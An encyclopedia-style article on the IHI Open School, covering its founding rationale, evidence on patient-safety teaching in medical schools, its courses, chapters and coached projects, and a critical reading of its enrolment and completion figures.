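# The IHI Open School: free online patient-safety education outside the formal curriculum

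## Why did IHI start a school outside the medical schools?

The IHI Open School is a programme of online courses and local student groups in patient safety and quality improvement, for students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and other health professions. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation in Boston, launched it on 15 September 2008 and kept it free for students until May 2025. Students signed up on IHI's website rather than through their universities, many of which taught the two subjects briefly or not at all.

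Patient safety is the prevention of harm caused by care itself, and the study of how that harm arises. *Safety on the syllabus* (American Medical News, 2010) reprinted a lesson on it from the University of Missouri–Columbia. Students receive the case of an infant who died of a medication overdose after a chain of errors that began when a phone call distracted the doctor writing the order. They then work out what else let the mistake reach the child, from staffing and equipment to team communication.

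Quality improvement means testing and measuring changes in how care is delivered in order to get better results. *In Focus*, Hostetter's overview for the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, describes how the educator Linda Headrick came to see the need for it. Around 1990 she took part in a trial of ways to get young doctors to screen patients for lipid disorders such as high cholesterol. One group heard a lecture, a second also found reminders of the guidelines on patients' charts, and a third also received advice about each patient. All three groups screened at about the same rate, and doctors who did well on a test about lipid disorders screened no more than the rest. A survey of the doctors found two likely reasons, neither of which more teaching about lipids would have fixed. They had too little time, and the form for ordering the screening test confused them.

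IHI has worked on problems of this kind since 1991, using methods it adapted from manufacturing, aviation and aerospace. Donald Berwick, a physician who co-founded IHI, was still its president when the Open School began. By then IHI had run two national campaigns, 100,000 Lives and 5 Million Lives, to persuade hospitals to adopt specific safety practices.

American doctors spend four years in medical school and then several more in residency, which is supervised hospital training. The formal curriculum is what a school or residency programme requires or gives credit for. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits medical schools and sets standards for them, and the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) does the same for residencies. Only a school can add a course to its formal curriculum, though an accreditor can press it to do so.

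### IHI's stated reason

Jill Duncan, a nurse who directed the Open School in its early years, said IHI wanted to bring improvement and safety directly to students because academic organisations were teaching the subject "in a very limited capacity — some not at all" (*IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers*, an article for hospital quality managers). Eight months after the launch, she had told O'Reilly (2009), in *Medical students taking free online courses in quality, safety*, that many universities were starting to teach it, "but change is slow in academic medicine". She also hoped that lecturers would use IHI's material in their own courses, so from the beginning IHI intended both to teach students outside their schools and to provide the schools with teaching material.

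Twelve days before the launch, a post on the programme's blog, *No more pencils no more books…* (IHI Open School, 2008), argued for the school from a graduate's point of view. The writer recalled four terms of biostatistics and then a first job in a large health care organisation, where people from different professions thought so differently that they misunderstood one another, with bad results in clinical settings. The school was therefore a single programme for all the professions. A post for the second anniversary (IHI Open School, 2010) recalled, though, that the start-up team had not known whether busy students would take on another commitment or whether faculty would accept the idea.

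Duncan's reason contains two claims that outsiders could check: that schools taught little, and that they were slow to change.

### How much schools taught before September 2008

The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. In spring 2000, researchers at Georgetown University surveyed 79 internal medicine clerkships, the ward rotations in which students learn adult medicine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which sponsored the study, reported in *Very Few Students in American Medical Schools Receive Training* (2001) that 16% of the clerkships gave formal lectures on adverse drug events. A news item on the same survey, *Limited curriculum for adverse drug events* (2001), added that 35% of the clerkship directors had little or no familiarity with the Institute of Medicine's report.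 The 16% covers lectures on one topic in one rotation, so it is a poor guide to whole schools.

For *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (2009), Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 110 clerkship directors in 2006, and 83 replied. A quarter, about 21, said their school had an explicit patient safety curriculum, while 72% agreed that students should learn the subject in medical school. American Medical News later described the curricula as "well-designed" instead of "explicit", though the directors had not said this.

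The lowest figure comes from Kane, Brannen and Kern (2008), in *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States*. They searched the national database in which medical schools list their courses, and found no entry on patient safety for any class that graduated before 2004. For the classes of 2007 and 2008, 13 of the 125 US schools (10.4%) had entries on it. Many of those courses included nothing that met the Institute of Medicine's definition of safety, "freedom from accidental injury due to medical care". The search probably undercounts, because, as Kane and colleagues acknowledged, schools may have abbreviated their entries or filed the subject under another name.

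An LCME survey of 126 medical schools in 2007–08 found a much higher figure. Two-thirds of the schools reported including patient safety in at least one required course, according to American Medical News.

The figures of ten per cent, a quarter and two-thirds can all be accurate, because the surveyors counted different things. The LCME's two-thirds could include a school with a single lecture on prescribing errors, which few directors would have called an explicit curriculum. The directors may also have missed some teaching, since most of it took place in the preclinical years, before students reached the directors' wards. One student's remarks show how much the answer depends on the question. Caitlin Schaninger, who led the Open School chapter at the University of Chicago, told O'Reilly in 2009 that her school taught topics in quality and safety. A year later she told American Medical News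 that she could not think of any dedicated time when every student had covered them.

Figures for how much safety teaching students received are harder to find than answers on whether they received any. David Nash of Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia estimated that the typical student got one day of expert teaching in quality and safety in four years. He gave no data for this, and his own school offered a master's degree in the subject. Some data from students point the same way. *The attitudes and experiences of trainees*, a study of how doctors tell patients about errors, surveyed 1,138 students, interns and residents at two US centres in 2003. Of the 880 who answered the question on training, 33% had received any in this skill, and 92% wanted it.

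The best-known verdict of the period, the Lucian Leape Institute's *Unmet Needs* (2010), is based on discussions rather than a survey. The Institute, a think tank within the National Patient Safety Foundation, brought together about 40 educators, regulators, students and patients in October 2008 and again in June 2009. They agreed that medical schools were "not doing an adequate job" of teaching what safe care requires, and called progress uneven at best and absent in some schools. The verdict carries weight because the participants included people from the ACGME and the Association of American Medical Colleges, who had little to gain from embarrassing the schools. It is not independent of IHI, though, because Berwick and an IHI senior vice president, James Conway, both belonged to the Institute. The group also asked for a new survey of what schools taught, which suggests that its members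 found the existing ones inadequate.

The first half of Duncan's reason therefore holds. Most schools touched on the subject somewhere, but only a minority, perhaps a quarter, had a curriculum for it. All of this evidence is about medical education, but only about 4,000 of the 12,000 students who had registered with the Open School by May 2009 were medical students. For nurses and pharmacists, IHI relied much more on its staff's own experience to make its case.

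### Why schools were slow

IHI started a school outside the medical schools partly because accreditors required little teaching of quality and safety. In 1999 the ACGME adopted six competencies that every resident must show. Two of these require residents to evaluate and improve their own care of patients and to understand the larger system in which they work. Hostetter found that residency programmes responded by hiring or retraining teachers, although many of the new courses were short or optional. Kane and colleagues read the requirements for eight specialties as of July 2007 and found that all of them mentioned safety, in almost the same words, but none stated what a programme had to teach. The LCME required even less of medical schools. They had to report where quality and safety appeared in their courses, but no standard required them to teach either.

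Medical schools also had no room for new material. Berwick and Finkelstein (2010) wrote in *Preparing Medical Students for the Continual Improvement of Health and Health Care* that schools cannot drop what they already teach, because students need it, and cannot add to it, because the timetable is full. Nash thought the claim that nothing could be dropped was overstated. He told American Medical News that schools gave ten lectures on the heart muscle cell when six would do.

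Even if medical schools had freed those four lectures, they would still have needed people to give them. Few lecturers had any training in patient safety, and experts convened by the Lucian Leape Institute reported that colleagues, department chairs and even deans often did not value such teaching. Improvement projects were also difficult because medical students leave each ward before a change there has had time to show results.

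A free online course outside the curriculum avoids most of these obstacles. It takes no hours from the timetable, does not depend on local experts, and needs no approval from a dean or accreditor. That is a sound reason for IHI's choice, but it does not address one of the experts' main complaints, that students pick up their habits from the senior doctors around them, in hospitals where juniors hesitate to question a decision. The experts directed their twelve recommendations to the deans, hospital chief executives and accreditors who have power over that setting. Berwick was working on both routes that autumn, and the expert group first met a month after IHI opened its own school.

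### Was it the first curriculum in the field?

In its thirtieth-anniversary press release in 2021, IHI went further than Duncan had, saying that in 2008 it had set out to develop the "first-ever formal curriculum" in improvement science, quality and safety for students, residents and health professionals. Several institutions had already been teaching such courses for years.

*Teaching Medical Students About Medical Errors and Patient Safety* (Halbach and Sullivan, 2005) describes a four-hour course that New York Medical College had required of its third-year students since July 2000, as part of the family medicine clerkship. A physician led a discussion of how errors happen, and the students read a few articles. Each student was then recorded admitting a mistake and apologising to an actor playing a patient, and a small group reviewed the recording. In three years 572 students took the course,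 and 89% of them said the exercise had made them more confident about discussing errors with patients. The evidence is mostly self-report from one college. Still, of the 307 former participants who answered a later questionnaire, only 9% said that any of their other third-year clerkships had formally dealt with medical errors, which supports IHI's general complaint.

Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, Nash's own school, piloted a one-day programme in 2004. Before it began, 160 of the college's third-year students averaged 36% on a ten-question test on medical errors. The next year 229 students attended a day of lectures and workshops, and 124 of them filled in a questionnaire both morning and evening. *Development and Evaluation of a 1-Day Interclerkship Program for Medical Students* (Moskowitz, Veloski and colleagues, 2007) reports that the share who felt able to speak up about an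 error rose from 40% to 72%. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Yet in March 2009 a Jefferson newsletter, in its report on the *1st Annual IHI Open School Chapter Congress*, explained that IHI had founded the Open School because schools did not typically offer quality and safety, "even as electives".

Residents had courses too. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston introduced an elective in quality improvement in 2000 and made it compulsory in 2006. Over three weeks, Hostetter writes, each resident investigated a recent error or complaint and tried to improve one process of care. By January 2009, enough curricula for students and residents had been published for a systematic review, *Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees* (Wong, Etchells and colleagues, 2010).

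The strongest evidence against the claim comes from IHI's own co-founder, Berwick. In 2010, he and Finkelstein, an adviser to the Open School, wrote that medical educators had been developing and testing curricula in improvement for "almost two decades". The Open School's staff made a similar point in their anniversary post that year, thanking participants for teaching them about earlier work.

The word "formal" is also a problem. It usually refers to what a school requires or gives credit for, and IHI built the Open School precisely because it could not decide that for any school. The anniversary release makes sense only if "formal" means a structured sequence of courses, and even then the New York and Boston courses came earlier. IHI could fairly have claimed a broader reach, because the courses in New York, Philadelphia and Boston each served one institution's own students or residents,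 while the Open School offered a single set of courses free to students of any health profession at any university.

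## What did the courses and chapters consist of?

IHI launched the Open School with a handful of courses. Chapters, the local groups that met under the programme's name, followed within six months, and by 2017 IHI had added coached improvement projects in hospitals and clinics. The *IHI Open School Faculty Guide* (Madigosky, Deitz and Fink, 2017) described all three for lecturers who wanted to use them. Deitz and Fink worked for IHI and Madigosky advised the Open School, so the guide is a good source on what the programme offered but a weaker one on how well it worked.

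### The Basic Certificate

The catalogue had more than 30 courses by 2017, and IHI counted 39 in 2025. Its core is the Basic Certificate in Quality and Safety, which a student earns by finishing 13 introductory courses in any order. IHI puts the total time at 17.75 hours, about twice the time David Nash thought the typical medical student spent learning the subject from experts in four years.

Five of the courses teach quality improvement (QI) and five teach patient safety (PS). The other three introduce leadership (L), person- and family-centred care (PFC) and the Triple Aim (TA), IHI's name for pursuing better care, better population health and lower costs together. The titles below come from IHI's *Introducing a New Group Subscription for Institutions of Higher Learning*, which announced the 2025 subscriptions.

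| Course | Title | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| QI 101 | Introduction to Health Care Improvement | The quality of care in the US and elsewhere, six aims for improving it, and why improvers look at whole systems |
| QI 102 | How to Improve with the Model for Improvement | Setting an aim, choosing measures, finding changes and testing them |
| QI 103 | Testing and Measuring Changes with PDSA Cycles | Running small tests in a clinic and measuring the results |
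| QI 104 | Interpreting Data: Run Charts, Control Charts, and Other Measurement Tools | Drawing charts and telling a real change from chance variation |
| QI 105 | Leading Quality Improvement | Managing a project to its end, the psychology of change, and work with other professions |
| PS 101 | Introduction to Patient Safety | Patients' accounts of harm, the culture of a safe workplace, and raising small problems early |
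| PS 102 | From Error to Harm | Kinds of unsafe act and how they lead to harm |
| PS 103 | Human Factors and Safety | Designing work so that errors are less likely or do less damage |
| PS 104 | Teamwork and Communication | Ways to pass on information and speak up in risky situations |
| PS 105 | Responding to Adverse Events | Talking to the patient, apologising, and supporting the staff involved |
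| TA 101 | Introduction to the Triple Aim for Populations | What shapes the health of a population besides medical care |
| PFC 101 | Introduction to Person- and Family-Centered Care | Bringing the wishes of patients and families into their care |
| L 101 | Introduction to Health Care Leadership | Leading colleagues with or without a senior post |

The certificate has not always required 13 courses. IHI offered fewer than that in 2008, and it later rewrote and renumbered much of the catalogue. An older edition of IHI's *Course Catalog* lists six introductory courses on improvement and seven on safety. One of them, on how to investigate the causes of an error, has since become a more advanced course outside the certificate. Students who "completed the certificate" in different years may therefore have done different amounts of work.

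Each course consists of several lessons of 15 to 45 minutes. A lesson mixes text, video and some online discussion, and usually ends with a reading list and five or six multiple-choice questions. The pass mark is 75%, which allows one wrong answer out of five or six. According to the Faculty of Dentistry's *How to Improve with the Model for Improvement*, a page for dentists in Ireland, students may retake a lesson until they are satisfied with their score. A pass therefore proves less than an examination would, since it shows only that the student went through the material and eventually got nearly all the questions right. Students also fill in a short survey to get the certificate for a course.

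Some lessons include practical work as well as reading. The first lesson of QI 102 presents the case of a hospital system in Saudi Arabia that cut infections in its neonatal intensive care unit to zero. Students then start their own improvement project and continue it through the later lessons. IHI's *QI 102* suggests that the method will work on anything from a hospital's infection rate to a game of tennis.

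### How the Model for Improvement works

The method is the Model for Improvement, developed by Associates in Process Improvement. A team starts by answering three questions: what it is trying to accomplish, how it will know that a change is an improvement, and what changes it could make.

The team answers the first question with an aim, which should state how much better, for whom and by when. For the second, it picks three kinds of measure. An outcome measure tracks what happens to patients, a process measure tracks whether staff carry out the steps that should help them, and a balancing measure tracks whether the change causes problems elsewhere. The third question produces ideas, which the team tests in plan-do-study-act (PDSA) cycles. In each cycle, it plans a small test and predicts the result, runs the test, compares the result with the prediction, and decides what to do next.

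In an invented example, a clinic sees 20 patients with diabetes a week. Diabetes can dull feeling in the feet and keep patients from noticing sores, so doctors should check for them. Over eight weeks, the clinic's doctors examined the feet of only about 40% of these patients. A student team aims to raise this to at least 80% by the end of week 15. Its outcome measure is the number of foot ulcers, its process measure is the share of these patients whose feet are examined each week, and its balancing measure is the average length of a visit, which is 20 minutes at the start.

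The team runs its first cycle on one day in week 9. One nurse will ask patients with diabetes to take off their shoes and socks before the doctor comes in, and the team predicts that the doctors will examine the feet of all five of her patients. They examine three. The nurse missed the other two because they had come in about a cough and the front of their notes didn't show that they had diabetes. The doctors examined every patient who had taken off their shoes, so bare feet did remind them. The team keeps the idea and looks for a way to identify patients with diabetes.

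In week 10 the team runs a second cycle, this time across the whole clinic. The receptionist puts a yellow sticker on the notes of every patient with diabetes the evening before the visit, and all the nurses follow the shoes-off rule. The team predicts 16 examinations out of 20 and gets 17. The average visit lasts 21 minutes, which the clinic accepts. All three missed patients had come without an appointment, so the receptionist starts putting stickers on walk-in patients' notes as they arrive.

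To see whether the gain lasts, the team draws a run chart, a line graph of one measure over time. Weeks 1 to 15 are on the horizontal axis and the percentage examined is on the vertical axis. The first eight points are 40, 35, 45, 40, 50, 35, 45 and 40. The team draws a horizontal line across the whole chart at their median, 40, and another at the goal of 80, and adds a note at each test. Week 9 is 35, because a test on five patients is too small to change the clinic's weekly figure. Weeks 10 to 15 are 85, 75, 80, 85, 80 and 90.

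One good week could be luck, so QI 104 teaches four rules for spotting patterns that chance alone would rarely produce. One rule is to look for six or more points in a row on the same side of the median. If nothing had changed at the clinic, each point would be about as likely to fall above the median as below it, and the chance of six given points all falling above it would be about one in 2⁶, or one in 64. The six points from week 10 onwards meet this rule.

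The chart is good evidence that the clinic's performance changed, but weaker evidence of why. If a new doctor with a special interest in diabetes had started in week 10, the line would look the same, and the team has no comparison clinic to rule this out. IHI's older course on measurement taught students that measuring for improvement differs from measuring for research. One difference is that the team accepts less certainty about causes so that it can get an answer within weeks. The team also learns nothing yet about ulcers, which are too rare for 15 weeks in one small clinic to show a difference, so the students would probably have moved on before the outcome measure showed anything.

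### Error, harm and the design of work

The safety courses begin by distinguishing errors from harm, since some errors never reach a patient and some patients come to harm without any clear error. IHI's *PS 102* explains why experts now focus less on reducing errors and more on reducing harm. Students learn psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard, such as a pharmacist's check, is a slice of cheese with holes in it. The next slice usually covers a hole, but a patient comes to harm when the holes in every slice line up.

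Reason also distinguished active errors, whose effects people feel at once, from latent errors, which are weaknesses in how an organisation sets up its work. In the case of the infant who died of an overdose, the doctor's faulty order was an active error. A routine that let phone calls interrupt doctors while they wrote orders would have been a latent error. PS 102 sorts unsafe acts into four types. A nurse who means to pick up one vial but takes the similar one beside it has made a slip, and one who forgets a dose has had a lapse. A doctor who prescribes the drug he intended, but for a condition the patient does not have, has made a mistake. Someone who knowingly skips the identity check has committed a violation.

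This classification matters because punishment might deter a violation but cannot stop people from forgetting. According to a summary sheet for an earlier version of the course, IHI's *Patient Safety 101*, only about 5% of medical harm comes from incompetent or ill-intentioned care, and the rest comes from competent people caught in bad circumstances. The sheet gives no source for this split, which looks too neat to be a measurement. It also estimates that voluntary reports capture 10 to 20% of errors, partly because staff fear punishment.

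PS 103 turns to human factors, the study of how people interact with their tools and surroundings, and its use in making work safer. The confusing order form in Linda Headrick's lipid trial was a problem of this kind. The course covers five design principles:

- Simplification removes unnecessary steps.
- Standardisation has everyone do a task the same way.
- Constraints make the wrong action harder.
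- Forcing functions make it impossible, as when a feeding tube has a connector that does not fit an intravenous line.
- Redundancy adds a second check.

IHI's *PS 103* includes a lesson on the risks of technology. Ordering drugs by computer, for example, removes the problem of bad handwriting, but a doctor can still click on the wrong patient.

Students in PS 104 learn scripts for moments when information is often lost, such as a change of shift. The best known is SBAR, in which the speaker gives the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation, in that order. SBAR can help a junior nurse who has to phone a senior doctor at night, because it makes a recommendation an expected part of the call.

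IHI's *PS 105* sets out four steps for staff to take after something has gone wrong, then covers who should speak to the patient first, who else needs to know, and when and how to apologise. Its last lesson is about the "second victim", the member of staff who was involved and may need counselling, time off or a role in preventing a repeat. An older, longer version also had students consider whether to tell patients about errors that caused little harm or never reached them.

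### Chapters

Students could take all of these courses alone. Chapters brought students together, usually from several health professions. Students led most chapters with the help of a faculty adviser, though Madigosky and colleagues also encouraged lecturers to start one where none existed. Advisers could help chapters gain access to the local hospital, and they stayed on when the student leaders graduated. Members studied improvement together, taught it to others at their university or hospital, and worked on projects. Some chapters also campaigned for changes to the curriculum.

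Emory's IHI Open School chapter, in Atlanta, is open to any current student at any US college or university. It runs a mailing list and planned a case competition for 2026. For group sessions, IHI published a set of games and case studies with notes for the discussion leader. In one game, players learn PDSA cycles by changing their technique from one attempt to the next to keep a coin spinning longer. In another, the red bead experiment made famous by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, players dip a paddle into a box of white and red beads while a "manager" praises those who draw few red ones and scolds those who draw many. The players' effort makes no difference, because the number of red beads they draw depends on what is in the box.

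A few chapters went much further. At Duke University in North Carolina, the chapter and faculty members built a programme that matched students from several professions with doctors and managers in the university's health system. The University of Cincinnati chapter worked with a local charity to set up a student-run clinic where students could practise quality improvement. Madigosky and colleagues picked these two as models from more than 830 chapters, so they show what a strong chapter could do but are little guide to what an ordinary one did.

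### Coached projects

A student without such a chapter could still do a guided project in a real health care setting through the Open School's Quality Improvement Practicum. The practicum's course, QI 301, appears as QI 201 in the older catalogue, which describes the steps. The six lessons take about an hour and a quarter, and the project takes the rest of the time.

The student first found a project and wrote a charter, a short plan built on the Model's three questions. For the invented clinic above, the charter would contain the 80% aim, the three measures and the idea of bare feet. On IHI's form, the student also named a sponsor in the health system and confirmed that a faculty adviser had approved the plan. IHI staff read the charter and sent written comments. The student then drew a cause-and-effect diagram, which sorts the possible causes of a problem into branches, ran several PDSA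 cycles and plotted the results on a run chart. Finally, the student wrote a summary report, which IHI also commented on, and received a Practicum Certificate. Working professionals could also follow the lessons, but IHI gave feedback only to students. Faculty advisers had their own guide, GME 207.

Some nursing schools built the practicum into their programmes. At the University of Stirling in Scotland, more than 600 students had completed projects by 2017, according to Madigosky and colleagues. Brian James, a teaching fellow there, told them that early setbacks put some students off but feedback at the end was often very positive. James taught on the programme himself, but his mention of the setbacks makes his account more believable. *Experiences of Newly Qualified Nurses' Engagement with Quality Improvement in Practice* describes a similar scheme, which a Scottish university began with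 its local health board in 2016. Student nurses there chose and tested changes during an eight-week placement.

IHI's other coached offering, Leadership and Organizing for Change, focused on getting people to act together. It was "semi-synchronous", with some work done at participants' own pace and some on a shared timetable. At Pennsylvania State University, nursing students who had taken Open School courses in a leadership class suggested adding Leadership and Organizing for Change to their practical training the next semester, and their professor agreed.

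### What a student could learn alone

Working alone at a screen, a student can learn the vocabulary, the three questions and how to read a run chart. QI 106, one of IHI's older courses, also had students fill in PDSA forms and plot data in a spreadsheet for simulated cases. Even a personal project on tennis teaches something, because the player has to predict a result and then check whether the prediction was right.

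A tennis player owns all the data and can change a serve without anyone's permission, but the students in the invented clinic needed a nurse to try the idea, a receptionist to do extra work and a manager to accept longer visits. They also had to try the idea to find out that the notes did not show who had diabetes, which no online lesson could have told them. Madigosky and colleagues compare improvement to clinical skills, which take practice and a mentor. In its *Quality Improvement Curriculum Checklist* (2017), IHI told schools planning projects to recruit coaches and involve the doctors, nurses and other staff of the units where students would work. A coach can also stop a student from taking on a problem too big for eight weeks.

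Learning to talk to a patient after an error also requires other people. At the University of Colorado, where Madigosky taught, medical students took PS 105 to prepare, then heard from patients, clinicians and hospital representatives who had been through adverse events. Afterward the students held small-group discussions and did role play. Madigosky believed the online course made them more thoughtful in the discussion, which is plausible, though she is not a neutral judge.

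Training programmes have combined the courses with coaching in different ways. *The Evaluation of an Interprofessional QI Program* describes the year-long Quality Improvement Academy at Amsterdam University Medical Center, which asks staff to complete all 13 certificate courses on their own, attend monthly meetings and carry out a project with a coach. *Integrating a quality improvement experiential platform into medical student education* describes a scheme that relied less on the courses and made the certificate optional. Its student teams worked on patient cycle time, the time a visit takes, at several clinics. They checked in with fellow students monthly and met faculty members quarterly.

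## How many students did it reach, compared with formal curricula?

By October 2021, IHI counted more than a million people enrolled in the Open School and more than seven million completed courses. Neither figure measures how many students learned the subject. In September 2010, the only date for which IHI published figures for every step from registration to certificate, three-quarters of registered students and residents had not finished a single course. Each person who completed the Basic Certificate also accounts for 13 of the seven million completions, one for each course.

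### IHI's own counts

IHI compiled all the counts itself and released them a few at a time. O'Reilly published the first in May 2009, and *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* includes one from about the following winter. IHI Open School's post for the programme's second anniversary has the fullest set. Ward, Jones and Carson-Stevens (2013) reported a total for early 2013 in their BMJ article, *IHI Open School's quality improvement initiative*.

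The web page of Emory's IHI Open School chapter gives two exact numbers but no date. They must be later than March 2013, because they exceed IHI's total for that month. They are probably earlier than February 2017, because by then the certificate required 13 courses, not the 16 on Emory's page. Madigosky and colleagues gave a count of chapters in their February 2017 faculty guide, and newer totals in a 2017 post for the Harvard Macy Institute, which trains teachers in the health professions. The last two rows come from IHI's 2021 anniversary release and the Open School's sign-up page.

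| Date | People signed up or taking part | People who finished a course | People who finished the certificate | Course completions | Chapters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 12,000 students | – | – | – | At 122 schools in 12 countries | O'Reilly |
| About winter 2009–10 | 22,000+ students | – | – | – | – | *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* |
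| September 2010 | 38,000+ students and residents | 9,000 | 700 | – | 250+ in 35 countries | IHI Open School |
| March 2013 | 150,000+ students and faculty | – | – | – | – | Ward and colleagues |
| Between 2013 and 2017 | – | 238,357 | 46,883 | – | – | Emory's IHI Open School chapter |
| February 2017 | – | – | – | – | 830+ | Madigosky and colleagues |
| 2017 | 550,000+ students and residents | – | – | 4 million+ | 850+ | Harvard Macy Institute |
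| October 2021 | 1 million+ people | – | – | 7 million+ | – | IHI |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 9 million+ | – | IHI |

The second column mixes different groups of people. The 38,000 of 2010 were students and residents with accounts on IHI's general website, and IHI counted 8,000 faculty members and deans separately. The 150,000 of 2013 included faculty. It may also have included working professionals, since the page *institute of healthcare improvement (IHI)*, from the chapter at the University of Newcastle in Australia, describes the same number as "students, faculty, and professionals". With the 8,000 added to the 2010 figure, the programme grew a little over threefold in two and a half years, rather than the fourfold that 38,000 and 150,000 suggest. The growth was smaller still if the 2013 figure includes professionals. By 2021 IHI was counting "people" of every kind, enrolled online or in chapters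 in more than 100 countries.

The newest count is nine million course completions. The sign-up page still showed that figure on 30 April 2026, but didn't give the number of people. IHI's *Impact in Action*, the highlights of its 2025 impact report, lists more than 8,300 holders of a separate safety certification for professionals but gives no total for the Open School. Completions rose by about three million between 2017 and October 2021 (roughly 700,000 a year) and by about two million in the next three and a half years (a little under 600,000 a year). IHI rounds its totals, so the slowdown may not be real. Later totals won't be comparable, because students have needed a paid subscription since May 2025.

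The chapter counts are the hardest to interpret. The anniversary post gives the number of chapters started, which may include some that closed when their leaders graduated. Some were not student groups. Jill Duncan said around the winter of 2009–10 that 25 chapters had begun in health systems, usually in the hospital's quality department. The University of Chicago's chapter had 25 members in May 2009. At that size, the 850 chapters of 2017 would have had about 21,000 members, or 4% of the students and residents who had taken part in the courses. One chapter is a weak basis for an estimate, but the average chapter would have needed well over 100 members to involve a fifth of those students and residents.

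### From registration to certificate

By September 2010, 38,000 students and residents had registered. Of these, 9,000 (24%) had finished at least one course, and 700 (1.8%) had finished all of the courses and earned a certificate. Those 700 were 8% of the people who had finished at least one course.

These percentages are low partly because many of the students had registered recently. Registrations stood at about 22,000 the previous winter, so some 16,000 of the 38,000 students had joined within the year. If none of these newcomers had finished a course yet, all 9,000 who had would come from the first 22,000, a rate of 41%. Some newcomers surely had finished one, so the rate for the earlier group was below 41%, though probably above 24%.

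Students had even less time to earn certificates. In May 2009 the Open School had six introductory courses, and IHI was still promising to offer a certificate when the set was complete. The 700 certificate holders therefore earned theirs in 16 months at most.

Some of the 29,000 people who did not complete a course may never have meant to take one. The Open School also offered case studies, video clips, journal articles and discussion boards, and students who signed up for those got what they wanted. It would therefore be wrong to call all 29,000 dropouts.

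According to Emory's figures, 20% of the students and residents who had finished a course had finished all 16 (46,883 of 238,357), two and a half times the share in 2010. Students who began early had had years to finish by then, and more schools may have been requiring the courses. Emory's page does not give the number of registrations, so it can't be used to calculate what share of those who signed up finished a course.

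People finish far more often when somebody organises them. ACQUIRE, which trains health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, enrolled more than 1,000 people from 10 countries in the certificate as a group, free of charge. ACQUIRE's *Transforming Healthcare through Quality Improvement* reports that 816 of them, or about 80%, completed all 13 courses. They were working professionals, including pharmacists, government officials and medical consultants, so they are not directly comparable to students. Still, the gap between 80% and 2% is too large for the difficulty of the courses to explain, since both groups took IHI's material online.

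### Why the average is about seven courses a person

Students and residents averaged a little over seven completions each in 2017 (four million among 550,000) and seven in 2021. At first glance, this suggests that the typical student got halfway through the certificate.

An average of seven could mean that half the students finished all 13 courses and the other half finished one. Emory's numbers suggest a similar but less even split. The 46,883 people who finished all 16 courses, about a fifth of the learners, account for about 750,000 completions. That would be four-fifths of the total if everybody else had stopped after one course.

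Open School courses that a school requires its students to take push the average up. If a nursing school requires the full certificate from a class of 150, the class adds 1,950 completions to IHI's total, as many as 1,950 volunteers who each take one course. Madigosky and colleagues wrote that many programmes required the courses for credit, graduation or certification, and that many asked trainees or staff to submit the certificate as proof of completion. Others offered the courses as a voluntary extra. When IHI ended free accounts, the first question in its list for learners was what to do if their college still required the courses (IHI, 2026).

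Researchers who publish on teaching quality improvement have also used the modules. *Virtual adaptation of traditional healthcare quality improvement training in response to COVID-19*, a review of distance teaching, cites six studies in which students completed IHI's modules and seven that used material written in-house, although it reports that most relied on IHI's.

Professionals probably raise the average as well. The 550,000 are students and residents only, but the 2017 post doesn't limit the four million completions to them. Qualified doctors and nurses can take the courses for continuing education credits, which many need to keep their licences, and IHI has recorded more than 1.7 million credits redeemed since 2008. ACQUIRE lists the 13 courses as 17.5 credit hours, or about 1.35 credits each. At that rate, the 1.7 million credits represent about 1.26 million completions, or 14% of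 the nine million. Some professionals never claim their credits, so their share is probably higher. If professionals also accounted for 14% of completions in 2017, students averaged about six courses instead of seven.

Completion counts can also leave out teaching that took place. A curriculum summary from East Tennessee State University (2019) shows that its medical school required second-year students to do the first two lessons of both PS 101 and PS 102 before a class discussion of a safety case. IHI counts whole courses, so if a course had more than two lessons, students who did only the assigned ones did not add to the total.

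### What schools taught after 2008

The ACGME requires every resident to take part in quality improvement and patient safety programmes. In *Engaging Learners Through Modules in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety*, Stewart, Lye and colleagues (2016) describe how their department at Baylor College of Medicine met this requirement. They wrote four short modules for paediatric residents, which a programme could fit into one rotation or spread over the whole residency. A programme could therefore meet the requirement for every resident with a few hours of teaching.

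No rule of that kind applied to medical students, and the best evidence about them is a survey. In 2006, about a quarter of internal medicine clerkship directors reported an explicit patient safety curriculum at their school. Jain, Aiyer and colleagues asked the directors a similar question in 2012 for *A National Assessment on Patient Safety Curricula in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2015). Ninety-nine replied, a response rate of 82%, and 41 of the roughly 90 who answered this question (45.6%) said that their school had one. The share had nearly doubled over a period that included the Open School's first four years.

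The directors may again have overlooked some teaching elsewhere in their schools, but their other answers suggest that much of the new teaching was thin. Only 15 directors, a fifth of those who answered, were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the clerkship. Asked about barriers, 78% named a lack of faculty time, 65% a lack of trained faculty and 38% the lack of a mandate from the dean's office.

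Interest among schools was growing by then. American Medical News reported that 43 schools had sent representatives to the first meeting on teaching quality held by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), in 2009. That is about a third of LCME-accredited schools, if all 43 were among them. Schools that sent representatives may not yet have taught the subject, so the figure measures only interest.

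Later writers still described a shortage of this teaching. *Patient safety and quality improvement education* (2013), a study of what students wanted from it, opens by saying that few medical schools had put a curriculum in place, even though the World Health Organization and the AAMC had endorsed the idea. In 2020 Stampfl, Shah and colleagues wrote that medical students still had limited exposure to the subject, which was why their IHI chapter had started running its own workshops. Neither statement gives a count, and both come from the introductions to articles about teaching the subject, where writers have a reason to stress the gap their work will fill.

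*Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* (2023) describes two reviews of published studies on improvement courses for doctors in training. The first, published in 2019, found 18 studies, 13 of them on courses for residents and five on courses for medical students. The second covered January 2019 to March 2022 and found 47, of which 38 were for residents and nine for students. These counts suggest that teaching grew for both groups, but faster for residents. They are only a rough guide, because a school that ran a course without publishing on it would not appear in either review.

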